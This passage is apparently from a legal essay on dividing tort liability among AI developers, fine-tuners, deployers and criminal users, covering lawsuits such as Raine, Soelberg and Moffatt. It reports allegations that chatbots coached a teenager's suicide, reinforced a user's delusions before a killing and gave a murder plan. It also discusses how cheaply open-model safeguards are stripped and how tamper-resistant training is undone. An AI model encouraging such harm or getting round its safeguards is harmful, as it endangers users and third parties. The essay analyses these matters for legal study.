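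The number of users also affects foreseeability, but foreseeing that some customer will commit a crime isn't enough for liability. The victim must also identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. Lawyers for several families suing OpenAI cite the company's own figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If one in ten million of them tried to plan a murder in a given week, that would be more than 70 people. Knife manufacturers can make a similar calculation, yet few people think they should pay for stabbings.

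### The garage under the World Trade Center

The people injured in the 1993 bombing also sued the Port Authority, with a very different result. The terrorists had driven a van full of explosives into the public car park under the towers. In 1985 the Port Authority's own security planners had warned that someone could do exactly this and recommended closing the car park to the public, but the Port Authority kept it open.

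In October 2005 a jury assigned 68% of the fault for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing to the Port Authority and 32% to the terrorists. An intermediate appeals court upheld that split in *Nash v. Port Authority of New York and New Jersey* (2008). In 2011 New York's highest court reversed the finding of liability by four votes to three. The majority held that the Port Authority was immune because its security decisions were a governmental function. The 68% share therefore never became a final basis for paying the victims as a group, but the court did not reject it as a poor comparison of fault. A private AI company would not have this immunity.

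The fertiliser manufacturers and the Port Authority faced claims about the same crime, but differed mainly in how much they knew and controlled. The manufacturers knew that someone might make a bomb. The Port Authority had a written warning about a particular method of attack at a place it managed, and a recommendation for preventing it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers resembles the manufacturers if it knows only that some users are violent, but is much closer to the Port Authority if its staff have read a user's plan and left the account open.

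A developer that publishes weights never sees what users type, so a victim would have to argue that the release itself was careless.

### Comparing a careless company with a criminal

Many people found it absurd that a jury gave the Port Authority more than twice the terrorists' share. The two factors in section 8 of the Restatement on apportionment don't easily explain the result, since the terrorists intended to kill and were the most direct cause of the deaths. The jurors may have considered who could have been expected to prevent the attack, and perhaps also who could pay.

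States disagree about whether juries should compare a careless defendant's fault with that of a deliberate wrongdoer. A California appeals court allowed the comparison in *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), where an attacker had injured a customer in a bar's car park. The jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the bar and 5% to the customer. The court held that the bar owed only 20% of the non-economic damages. The judges reasoned that if the attacker's fault didn't count, a careless defendant would be worse off when the other wrongdoer acted deliberately than when the other wrongdoer was also careless.

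In *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), a psychiatric patient with a history of aggression had badly beaten a nurse, who sued the patient's psychiatrist. The Supreme Court of Tennessee held that a jury should not compare a careless defendant's fault with an intentional wrongdoer's when the intentional wrong was the very risk the defendant had a duty to prevent. Otherwise the psychiatrist could reduce his liability by pointing to the violence he should have guarded against. Under this rule, if the duty of the three companies in the running example included protecting patients from poisoners, they could not use the husband's 60% share of the fault to reduce what they owe.

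Section 14 of the Restatement on apportionment offers a compromise. The jury assigns the criminal a percentage of fault, but a defendant that failed to protect the victim from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is jointly and severally liable for the criminal's share as well as its own. The jury can then put most of the blame on the poisoner, and the patient can still collect the full loss. But a company with 10% of the fault might have to pay all the damages from an attempted murder. Much would depend on how courts interpret "specific risk". The risk was specific for a clinic that knew about the husband's threats, but probably not for a developer that knew only of the general risk of crime.

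### OpenAI's defence in *Raine*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him through tying a noose and offered to help write a suicide note (Carrier Management, 2025). Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. OpenAI both developed and deployed ChatGPT, so the case does not involve a supply chain like the one in the running example.

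In its November 2025 response, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company wrote that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of service. In a passage that Futurism quoted, its lawyers attributed the harm "in whole or in part" to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".

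OpenAI owes nothing if Adam's misuse caused all of the harm, but if it caused only part, comparative fault could reduce the damages by his share. The complete defence is hard to prove because California's standard jury instruction on product misuse requires misuse so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. A teenager talking to a chatbot about suicide doesn't seem extraordinary. OpenAI had rules and safeguards for such conversations, so evidence that Adam broke the rules is also evidence that the company foresaw the danger.

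OpenAI can use the 100 referrals to argue that it took reasonable care and that Adam ignored good advice, but his parents can answer that the system repeatedly detected a crisis and continued the conversation. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, accused OpenAI of trying to "find fault in everyone else" and said Adam had used ChatGPT as it was programmed to act. OpenAI's lawyers also wrote that others had ignored Adam's cries for help, which suggests the company might ask a jury to consider the conduct of people outside the lawsuit.

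OpenAI could also rely on older suicide cases. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a negligent defendant is generally not liable for a suicide if the person understood what they were doing and could have controlled the impulse, but may be liable if the negligence produced an impulse the person could not control. Adam's parents could reply that this rule developed for defendants who had injured someone in an ordinary accident, and that it fits less well when the alleged negligence was a failure to prevent suicide, because the risk of suicide is then what made the conduct negligent.

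No court appears to have decided any of this. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy combined *Raine* with 11 other California cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431, and paused them until they had a coordination judge (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI had supported combining the cases, and Adam's father had opposed it. In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" rather than a product, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). That argument could defeat the strict liability claims but would leave the negligence claims in place.

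The group has since grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

### When the user kills someone else

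On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, which allegedly reinforced his delusion that family and friends were spying on him and trying to kill him. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in a California state court, and its case is now part of JCCP 5431. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court in *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*.

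Fortune (2025) reports that the bank also sued Microsoft, alleging that Microsoft approved the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT in 2024 knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. That claim could raise the question of how to divide fault among two companies and a killer, although Microsoft is accused of approving the release rather than building or deploying the model.

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss *Lyons* or pause it until the state case ended. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death, but his reasons bear on how a court might decide that question. He wrote that encouraging delusions and violence towards others is "not necessarily coextensive" with encouraging delusions and self-harm, Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports. What OpenAI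 knew about one risk might also differ from what it knew about the other. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes the federal case as focusing on the suicide and the state case on the killing.

The distinction fits the third Restatement's test. A jury might find that OpenAI should have protected users from suicide but had no reason to expect a murder. The bank's best answer is that the chatbot allegedly endorsed Soelberg's belief that his mother was trying to kill him. If it did, an attack on her was much easier to foresee than an attack on a stranger.

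Soelberg's fault would also affect the two cases differently. Suppose that both juries assign 30% of the fault to OpenAI and 70% to Soelberg, California law applies, and each estate's loss is $600,000 economic and $400,000 non-economic. In *Lyons*, Soelberg is the victim, so his 70% reduces the whole award and his estate recovers $300,000. In the bank's case, he is another wrongdoer, so OpenAI would owe all of the economic loss and 30% of the non-economic loss, or $720,000 in total. If his crime were a superseding cause, the bank would recover nothing from OpenAI.

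Other lawsuits test what a company must know about a particular user. In a Florida case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A lawsuit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband. If the plan was in a conversation on OpenAI's servers, the company had access to the warning, but perhaps no employee saw it. Courts will have to decide when text that only a machine has processed counts as something the company knew or should have known.

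Misuse is easier to foresee when a company has received a specific complaint. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said that it had suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, while her lawyer said that the company had refused to act for months. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered the account to stay blocked. If OpenAI had ignored such a complaint and the man had then attacked her, the company could hardly have argued that the attack was unforeseeable.

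These facts also suggest how superseding cause might divide liability in a longer supply chain. If a deployer hosts the chatbot and receives the complaint, it may remain liable for the attack while the developer of the underlying model may not.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence should be the main basis for claims against the developers of general-purpose models. He prefers it to strict liability partly because it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. If a developer had to pay for every crime users committed with its model, however careful it had been, it might withhold a model that does far more good than harm. Under negligence, a court can weigh those wider benefits when deciding which precautions were reasonable.

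Ramakrishnan would also make carelessness easier to prove in some cases. If a model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, he would let the victim's claim reach a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. A model that coached the husband through the poisoning would arguably qualify, since a person who did the same would be an accomplice. The comparison is weaker if he got the model's help by pretending to be a novelist, because a decent human expert might have believed him too. Even when the proposal applies, the developer could still argue that the husband's crime was a superseding cause.

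One objection to a negligence standard is that it leaves some victims uncompensated. If all three companies took reasonable care, the poisoned patient has a claim only against her husband, although the companies earned money from the model he used. Supporters of strict liability would make the companies pay as a cost of doing business.

A more serious objection, partly because Ramakrishnan raises it himself, is that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. The rules on superseding cause add to the problem. A developer that tests whether its model will help plan a poisoning creates documents that a victim can later use to show that the crime was foreseeable. A competitor that never ran the test can say, as ICI did, that it had no reason to expect the crime.

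The law partly addresses this problem, because courts also consider what a company *should* have foreseen. Once reasonable developers routinely test for a danger, failing to test for it is itself careless. But this doesn't work for dangers that nobody has studied yet, which developers are best placed to discover. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law can't solve this problem alone, and that government agencies or neutral outside experts need the power to check whether developers are investigating the risks properly.

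## Does releasing the weights openly raise or lower the developer's share?

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes almost all of its decisions about the model before people start using it, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers keeps making decisions for as long as people use it. A victim who wants a jury to assign a share of the fault to a developer that published the weights therefore usually has to criticise the release.

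A victim might argue that the developer should not have released the model at all. The jury would then have to decide what would have happened without the release. In the running example, the fine-tuner would probably have downloaded another company's model, perhaps with refusals just as fragile, and the patient might have received the same advice. The victim might instead argue that the developer should have prepared the model better or published a clearer warning. The fine-tuner would presumably still have used the model, so the jury would only have to decide whether the improvement would have prevented the injury. Most victims will probably do better with this second argument, unless the model could do something dangerous that no rival could.

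### What changes when the weights are public

Lawyers can use each of the main differences between open and hosted models for or against the developer.

| Fact about open weights | Argument for a larger share | Argument for a smaller share |
|---|---|---|
| No recall | The developer knew it could not correct every copy later, so it should have tested more carefully first | It could not stop the harm after someone discovered the flaw |
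| No monitoring or account bans | It chose to give up protections that a hosted model would have had | It never saw the warning signs |
| No sale to the injured person, or contract with them | Its duty of care does not depend on a contract, and the victim never agreed to limit its liability | It may have earned nothing from the use that caused the harm |
| Many unknown modifiers | Some of them were bound to weaken the safeguards | It could not check their work, and they made their own choices |

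The arguments for a larger share mostly concern what the developer did before release, while those for a smaller share mostly concern what it could do afterwards. Both can be right in the same case. Open release therefore seems to change which mistakes a jury can blame on the developer, without consistently raising or lowering its share. Skipping an easy test is more serious when no later correction will reach every copy. But if only monitoring would have prevented the harm, as when a user spends months planning an attack in conversations with a chatbot, the developer's share should be smaller and may well be zero.

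A developer that gives its weights away can still be liable for negligence, which does not require a sale. Strict products liability normally applies to commercial suppliers, but section 20 of the American Law Institute's volume on products liability includes businesses that give products away to promote their other commercial activities. That definition could cover a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service, but probably not a student who posts a model for fun.

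"Open" also covers several kinds of release. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) calls the division of AI into open and closed a dangerous oversimplification. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers publish the weights but keep the training data or some of the code private. This could matter to a jury, because if the wrong dose came from the base model's training data, a fine-tuner that had no access to the data has a good excuse for missing it. The excuse is weaker if the developer published the data.

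Some developers publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, though Özcan and colleagues note that these terms are hard to enforce. A ban on unsupervised medical advice, for example, would be some evidence that the developer had warned the fine-tuner, but it would also be evidence that the developer expected somebody to build a product that gives such advice.

### Safeguards that developers expect others to remove

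Anyone who has downloaded an open model can remove its safeguards cheaply and with little expertise, and developers know this. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models without their original safeguards, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

A developer therefore can't credibly claim to be surprised that someone removed the model's refusals. If it argues that the tampering was a superseding cause, the victim can answer that the likelihood of tampering was part of what made the release risky. The developer also can't rely much on refusals to justify publishing the model, because it knew that some people would use the model without them.

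This doesn't make every open release careless, since some models could do little harm even without their safeguards. Whether a release is careless depends on how much harm the model could do without them, and whether the developer took reasonable steps to find out and reduce that harm. The limits in *O'Neil* and *Robinson* still apply, so foreseeing the tampering is not enough to make the developer liable. The person who deliberately removes the safeguards should normally bear a larger share of the fault than the developer, because they foresee the result more clearly.

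Accidental removal is harder to judge, partly because standard tests often miss it, according to research that Özcan and colleagues cite. If the fine-tuner in the running example ran the usual tests and they found nothing, that would help its case. A developer that knew about the problem but never told its users which test would reveal it would have a weaker case.

### What reasonable care could require before release

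Filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, probably has the best record of any precaution. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that filtering has greatly reduced what some models know about biological threats. One filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training, although it also discarded many harmless documents. The effect seems to last better when a filter removes a whole field of science than when it targets a general tendency, such as answering harmful requests. However, a user can still give the model a textbook containing the missing information.

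Filtering would have done little to protect the patient in the running example. She was hurt by a wrong dose, and a developer can't remove everything about doses without making the model much less useful for medicine. At most, the developer could have checked the medical material for errors.

Tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make safeguards survive later changes to the model, would address her problem more directly, but it was not reliable as of March 2026. Casper and colleagues found that outside testers had undone these defences with far less effort than their inventors reported, and that the sturdier methods tended to make models less knowledgeable and fluent. A jury would have little reason to call a developer careless for omitting a method that would probably have failed.

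Testing modified versions is easier to demand. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025, trained copies of it to perform malicious tasks, and released it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without publishing comparable tests. When Casper and colleagues published their review, they knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

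A developer that skipped these tests could argue that it followed industry custom. But courts usually treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, not proof, because a whole industry can be careless. And OpenAI has shown that the tests are practical. Its standard for release is more questionable, because if each developer only has to show that its model is not much more dangerous than those already available, many small increases could add up to a large one. OpenAI was also testing for deliberate misuse, so similar tests might not reveal that well-intentioned medical fine-tuning makes a model answer dosing questions it used to refuse.

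Staged release might have helped the patient most. The developer first hosts the model or gives it to a limited group, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights later. If a few health companies had fine-tuned the model on the developer's servers for three months, the developer could have noticed the refusals failing while it could still fix them. The main drawback is delay, which is easier to justify for a model with new abilities than for a minor update.

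### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot has published figures on what filtering can achieve. Its Kimi K3 model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws during further training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced this ability to security material in the general training data and security exercises at a later stage. Moonshot removed both from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model it planned to publish, and kept the ordinary coding exercises.

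Moonshot then tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, the release version solved 81%, and the older K3 solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. That would be a kind of staged release, though less than two weeks is a short time to watch for problems.

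In many states, a victim who claims that a product's design was defective has to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version the manufacturer could have made at an acceptable cost. Moonshot's work is good evidence that such a design is feasible. The company found the source of a dangerous ability, removed some of it and measured the effect before release. The resulting model, K3.1 Pro, still performed well, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. However, the comparison with the unfiltered version was about hacking, so it doesn't show how much ordinary coding ability the model lost through filtering.

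The figures are less helpful on causation. Suppose a competitor published a model like the unfiltered version, and a criminal used it to break into a hospital's computers. If the filtered version can solve only tasks that the unfiltered one also solves, filtering would have stopped about 10% of the successful break-ins (9.5 out of every 90.5), but the hospital has to show that filtering would more likely than not have stopped this one. An expert could test both kinds of model on the flaw the criminal used, but someone would first have to train a filtered version of the competitor's model, which could be very expensive.

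Someone hacked with K3.1 Pro itself might argue that the safer alternative was to stop at K3. On the same assumption, that would have prevented about 59% of the successful break-ins, enough to meet the more-likely-than-not standard. But a court might well see K3 as an inferior product rather than a safer design of the same product. On Moonshot's stress test for factual mistakes, 23.4% of K3's claims were false, compared with 8.3% for K3.1 Pro, so stopping at K3 would have left other users with more wrong answers.

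In defending the release, Moonshot argues that open access helps people who protect software. It also ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test. The DeepSeek comparison is stronger, because a criminal without K3.1 Pro could have downloaded V4.1-Flash instead. Closed models are less useful to criminals, since the companies that run them can detect misuse and close accounts.

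A developer can't always blame tampering. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government testers found K3's original safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. A developer that receives such a finding before publishing the weights would have trouble blaming a later modifier for removing safeguards that already didn't work.

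### A safer version that users disliked

No lawsuit over physical or personal harm from an open-weight model appears to have reached judgment. The closest case is a class action in California federal court. The five plaintiffs sued because other people had turned their childhood photographs into sexual images. In July 2026 their lawyers added Stability AI, which publishes the image model Stable Diffusion, to an existing claim against xAI, which runs the chatbot Grok. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that the claims include negligence and defective design.

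The claim against Stability AI involves a supply chain in which, according to the complaint, one perpetrator used a phone app that relied on the company's tools. Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, describes Stability AI's models as the basis for many such apps.

The plaintiffs have a stronger alternative design to point to than most plaintiffs do, because they say Stability AI had already released it. The company filtered sexual material out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, then allegedly relaxed the restrictions in later versions after users complained. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* quotes the complaint as saying that this abuse was foreseeable without "appropriate model-level safeguards". Stability AI told NPR that it had robust safeguards and that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically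 wrong".

Research cited by Michigan Public offers some evidence about the safeguard's drawbacks, finding that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it. A jury could consider what lawful users lost, but it would have to weigh that against the harm to children. Lost popularity alone seems a poor reason to abandon an effective safeguard.

The plaintiffs may still have trouble proving causation. Nobody could withdraw version 1 once it was published, so an app maker that disliked version 2 could have kept using version 1. The plaintiffs would need to identify which version the app used, or argue that publishing version 1 was itself careless.

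The same lawsuit also shows how monitoring can add to a company's legal exposure. The plaintiffs accuse xAI of failing to give investigators information about a perpetrator who had used Grok. They can't easily make that accusation against Stability AI, which generally can't see what people do with its published models. Records of misuse can help a company prevent more harm, but a jury can also blame the company for ignoring them.

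### Does giving a model away earn immunity?

*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) criticises the tacit assumption that developers of open-source AI are automatically immune from liability. Choi compares this supposed immunity to charitable immunity, a doctrine that once prevented many patients from suing charitable hospitals for careless treatment, partly on the grounds that damages would use up money donated for good works. Most American states abolished or limited the doctrine during the twentieth century. A charitable hospital can help thousands of people and still owe damages to someone it carelessly injures, and Choi thinks the same should be true of a developer that gives away a model.

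In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) similarly compares donated code to donated food or blood. Under the common law, a donor's generosity made no difference to liability, but legislatures later added limited protections. A 1996 federal statute, for example, protects people who donate food to charities in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm. Most states treat supplying blood as a service, which generally rules out strict liability but not negligence claims. A legislature could protect small open-source developers similarly. European product liability law already exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity.

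Choi's comparison is a persuasive argument against immunity, but it doesn't determine how large a developer's share should be. It may also be too generous to large companies. Moonshot, for example, also offers K3.1 Pro through its own apps, so its release of the weights would look less like a donation than a researcher's does. The unpaid researcher is a harder case because even a weak lawsuit could cost more than the researcher can afford, although reasonable care would require little testing of a small, harmless model.

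### Should responsibility follow control?

Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, agrees that developers should answer for some harm but worries that the debate puts too much weight on the decision to release. In his view, developers should answer for training, testing and release, product builders for what the finished system can do and when it needs a person's approval, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert founded Drupal, free software for building websites. Its maintainers are not responsible for a fraudulent website that someone builds with their code, but they control how they handle a report of a security flaw. They keep it private until a fix is ready and then tell site owners to upgrade.

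Buytaert's position is closer to Choi's than it first appears, since both would hold a developer responsible for a careless release. Buytaert would let governments block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. That test is for banning a model in advance, and a release could easily avoid a ban but still be careless enough to justify damages.

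How much control each company had depends on when jurors measure it. Before release, the developer controlled everything about the base model. By the time the patient was injured, it had almost no control over the system, and the clinic chain had a great deal. If jurors considered only the moment of injury, a developer could avoid responsibility by giving up control it could have kept, but considering only the release would ignore the clinic's failure to check the answers. It is better to judge each company by what it could have done when it made its own decisions, which the factors in section 8 of the Restatement on apportionment allow.

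People who defend open models also fear that liability would discourage useful work. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group, warned the US government that broad regulation based on speculative risks could undermine democratic values. This objection is weaker against a negligence claim, because the victim has to prove an actual injury and identify a reasonable precaution. But open release does have benefits. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let outside researchers study the safety of a model close to the most advanced ones. A jury can weigh such benefits, but they are a weak reason for skipping a cheap test that would not have reduced them.

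### Sites that host modified models

A model host usually trains no models itself, but it can take models down, restrict downloads or show where a model came from. Civitai, a site where people share image models, is the best-known host under pressure to take such steps. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn* reports that researchers found 86% of deepfake requests on the site involved small add-on files that make a model generate things it was not trained to generate. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. But Biometric Update reports that deepfake requests and responses remained on the site.

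A negligence claim against a host would depend heavily on what the host knew. Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025, and Casper and colleagues note that large hosts can struggle to find models that violate their policies. A host has a much weaker excuse if it receives a detailed complaint about one model and leaves that model up for six months. Even then, the victim would have to show that removing the model would have prevented or reduced the harm, which is difficult if the perpetrator already had a copy.

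American hosts would also rely on Section 230, a federal law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. A site that only stores files can plausibly argue that an uploaded model is such content. The argument is weaker if the site also runs the model to generate the harmful image.

Hugging Face and Stability AI are defendants in a lawsuit over copyright in about 104,000 car photographs, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Section 230 does not cover intellectual property claims, so the case is unlikely to settle whether a host can be liable when a model it stores helps someone injure another person.

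## What is the deployer responsible for?

The patient in the running example has probably never heard of the developer or the fine-tuner, so she will sue the clinic chain first. Mark Lemley, a law professor quoted by Stanford Law School, says liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology. The deployer may then have a claim against the company that designed or trained the model, though he thinks much will depend on whether the deployer fine-tuned it.

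Courts have said little about what a clinic owes its patients when it uses AI. According to Stanford's Scope blog, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha analysed more than 800 tort cases involving AI and conventional software because few court decisions had involved AI. For now, lawyers mostly have to reason from general negligence law.

### The clinic chain's own mistakes

The chain may have chosen an unsuitable model. A model that explains blood tests well may be bad at dosing, and the chain would have little excuse if it never asked which uses the fine-tuner had tested. The chain may also have configured the model poorly, for example by connecting it to an outdated drug list. Or it may have given the model too much authority. Letting the model draft a reply for a nurse is much safer than letting it tell a patient how many tablets to take.

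The chain may also be at fault for not testing the model on the kinds of patients it treats, but the patient has to show that testing would probably have caught the error. Suppose the model gives the dangerous dose in 180 of 1,000 runs of her question. Asking it ten times would have about an 86% chance of revealing the error. If the rate is 2 in 1,000, ten attempts would have only about a 2% chance, and the chain would need roughly 350 attempts for an even chance. Skipping a short test is therefore a strong basis for liability only when the error is common.

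Human review can fail even when a nurse approves every answer. If the chain gives one nurse 400 conversations to check in a shift, the main mistake is the schedule. Choi notes that employers share liability for careless acts employees commit within the scope of their work, so the chain can't avoid liability by blaming the nurse.

The chain may also ignore complaints or updates. If two patients had already reported the same wrong dose, a jury might raise the chain's share from 30% to 50%, because the chain then knew about the specific danger. Ignoring a corrected version of the base model is less clearly careless, because the fine-tuner may need to retrain and retest its own model first. The chain could still switch off dosing advice while it waits.

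Avoiding AI may not always be the careful choice. Older software that supports clinical decisions has prevented injuries, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI suggests that courts could eventually see a failure to adopt new tools as harmful. The chain can therefore argue that deploying a model was reasonable, but it still has to defend how it did so.

### Liability that does not depend on those mistakes

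In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. It linked to another page on the site that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

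In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

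The claim was negligent misrepresentation, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The decision therefore doesn't make companies automatically liable for their chatbots, though it is often read that way. Still, the tribunal needed very little evidence to find a lack of care. The airline never explained what kind of chatbot it used, and the tribunal relied mainly on its failure to explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. A US court need not follow the decision, but the patient could use its reasoning if the clinic chain claimed that the model's advice wasn't the chain's own.

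*Moffatt* also doesn't address how to divide the loss, because no software supplier was a party to the case. Treating the model's words as the clinic's own lets the patient sue the clinic, but it doesn't give the clinic a claim against the developer. To recover from the developer, the clinic would have to show that the developer was itself liable to the patient, or rely on a contract.

**Seller's liability** is stricter. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), after a driver crashed his new Ford, the Supreme Court of California held that the dealer, as well as Ford, could be strictly liable for a defect. It reasoned that dealers are part of the business of getting products to the public, may be the only company a victim can reach, and can pressure manufacturers. Many states have since passed laws that protect sellers who did nothing wrong, often with an exception if the victim can't recover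 from the manufacturer.

Strict product liability fits a company that sells a medical chatbot by subscription better than it fits a clinic, because courts usually treat health care as a service even when it involves products. In *Silverhart v. Mount Zion Hospital* (1971), a needle broke during surgery, and a California appeals court refused to hold the hospital strictly liable because it had used the needle rather than sold it. The clinic chain could make the same argument about its model, and could also argue that software isn't a product.

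Some duties are also **nondelegable**, meaning that a person who hires a contractor to perform them is still liable if the contractor is careless. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a car's brakes failed about three months after a mechanic had overhauled them badly. The driver had no reason to suspect a problem, but the Supreme Court of California held her liable for the mechanic's negligence.

Hospitals sometimes have duties that they cannot delegate. In *Jackson v. Power* (1987), a 16-year-old who had fallen from a cliff lost the use of both kidneys after emergency treatment by a doctor who was an independent contractor. The Supreme Court of Alaska held that the hospital could not delegate its duty to provide careful emergency care. Alaska's legislature later limited this rule. A court could extend the same idea to a clinic that delegates patient advice to a software company that fine-tunes a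 model, but the clinic would not be liable under this rule if the company had taken every reasonable precaution.

A clinic that is liable only as a seller, or only for another company's carelessness, can generally recover from that company everything it paid, under Section 22 of the Restatement on apportionment. A clinic that made its own mistakes has a much weaker claim. The table assumes that no contract changes the result.

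| Why the clinic chain is liable | What it can recover from the developer |
|---|---|
| It was careless | Up to the developer's share, if the developer is also liable and the chain has paid more than its own share |
| The model's statements count as its own | Nothing for that reason alone |
| It sold a defective product | Everything it paid, if the developer supplied the defect and the chain was not at fault |
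| It could not delegate its duty | Everything it paid, if it hired the developer and only the developer was careless |

A developer that merely published weights would rarely fall into the last row, because the clinic never hired it to do anything.

Suppose the chain in the running example was blameless but liable as a seller, and the other parties' shares kept the same proportions to one another. The patient would bear about 7% of the $1,000,000 loss and could collect about $929,000 from the chain. The chain could then recover all of it, leaving the developer to bear about $286,000 and the fine-tuner about $643,000. In the original example, the chain was careless and had to bear $300,000 itself.

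### When a vendor does part of the deployer's job

A software vendor may do so much of a deployer's work that a court gives it some of the deployer's legal duties. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He alleges that he was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination but did not sue any of the employers.

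Federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let Mobley pursue the claim that it was an agent, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) repeats her reasoning. Employers had allegedly given Workday traditional hiring tasks, including rejecting applicants, so its software was "participating in the decision-making process" rather than mechanically applying the employers' criteria. By contrast, a spreadsheet company would not become an agent if an employer used its program to filter out applicants over 40.

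The case was still undecided in late 2026. The May 2025 order provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join a group claim. In June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law and a disability claim to proceed (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She then refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claim (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

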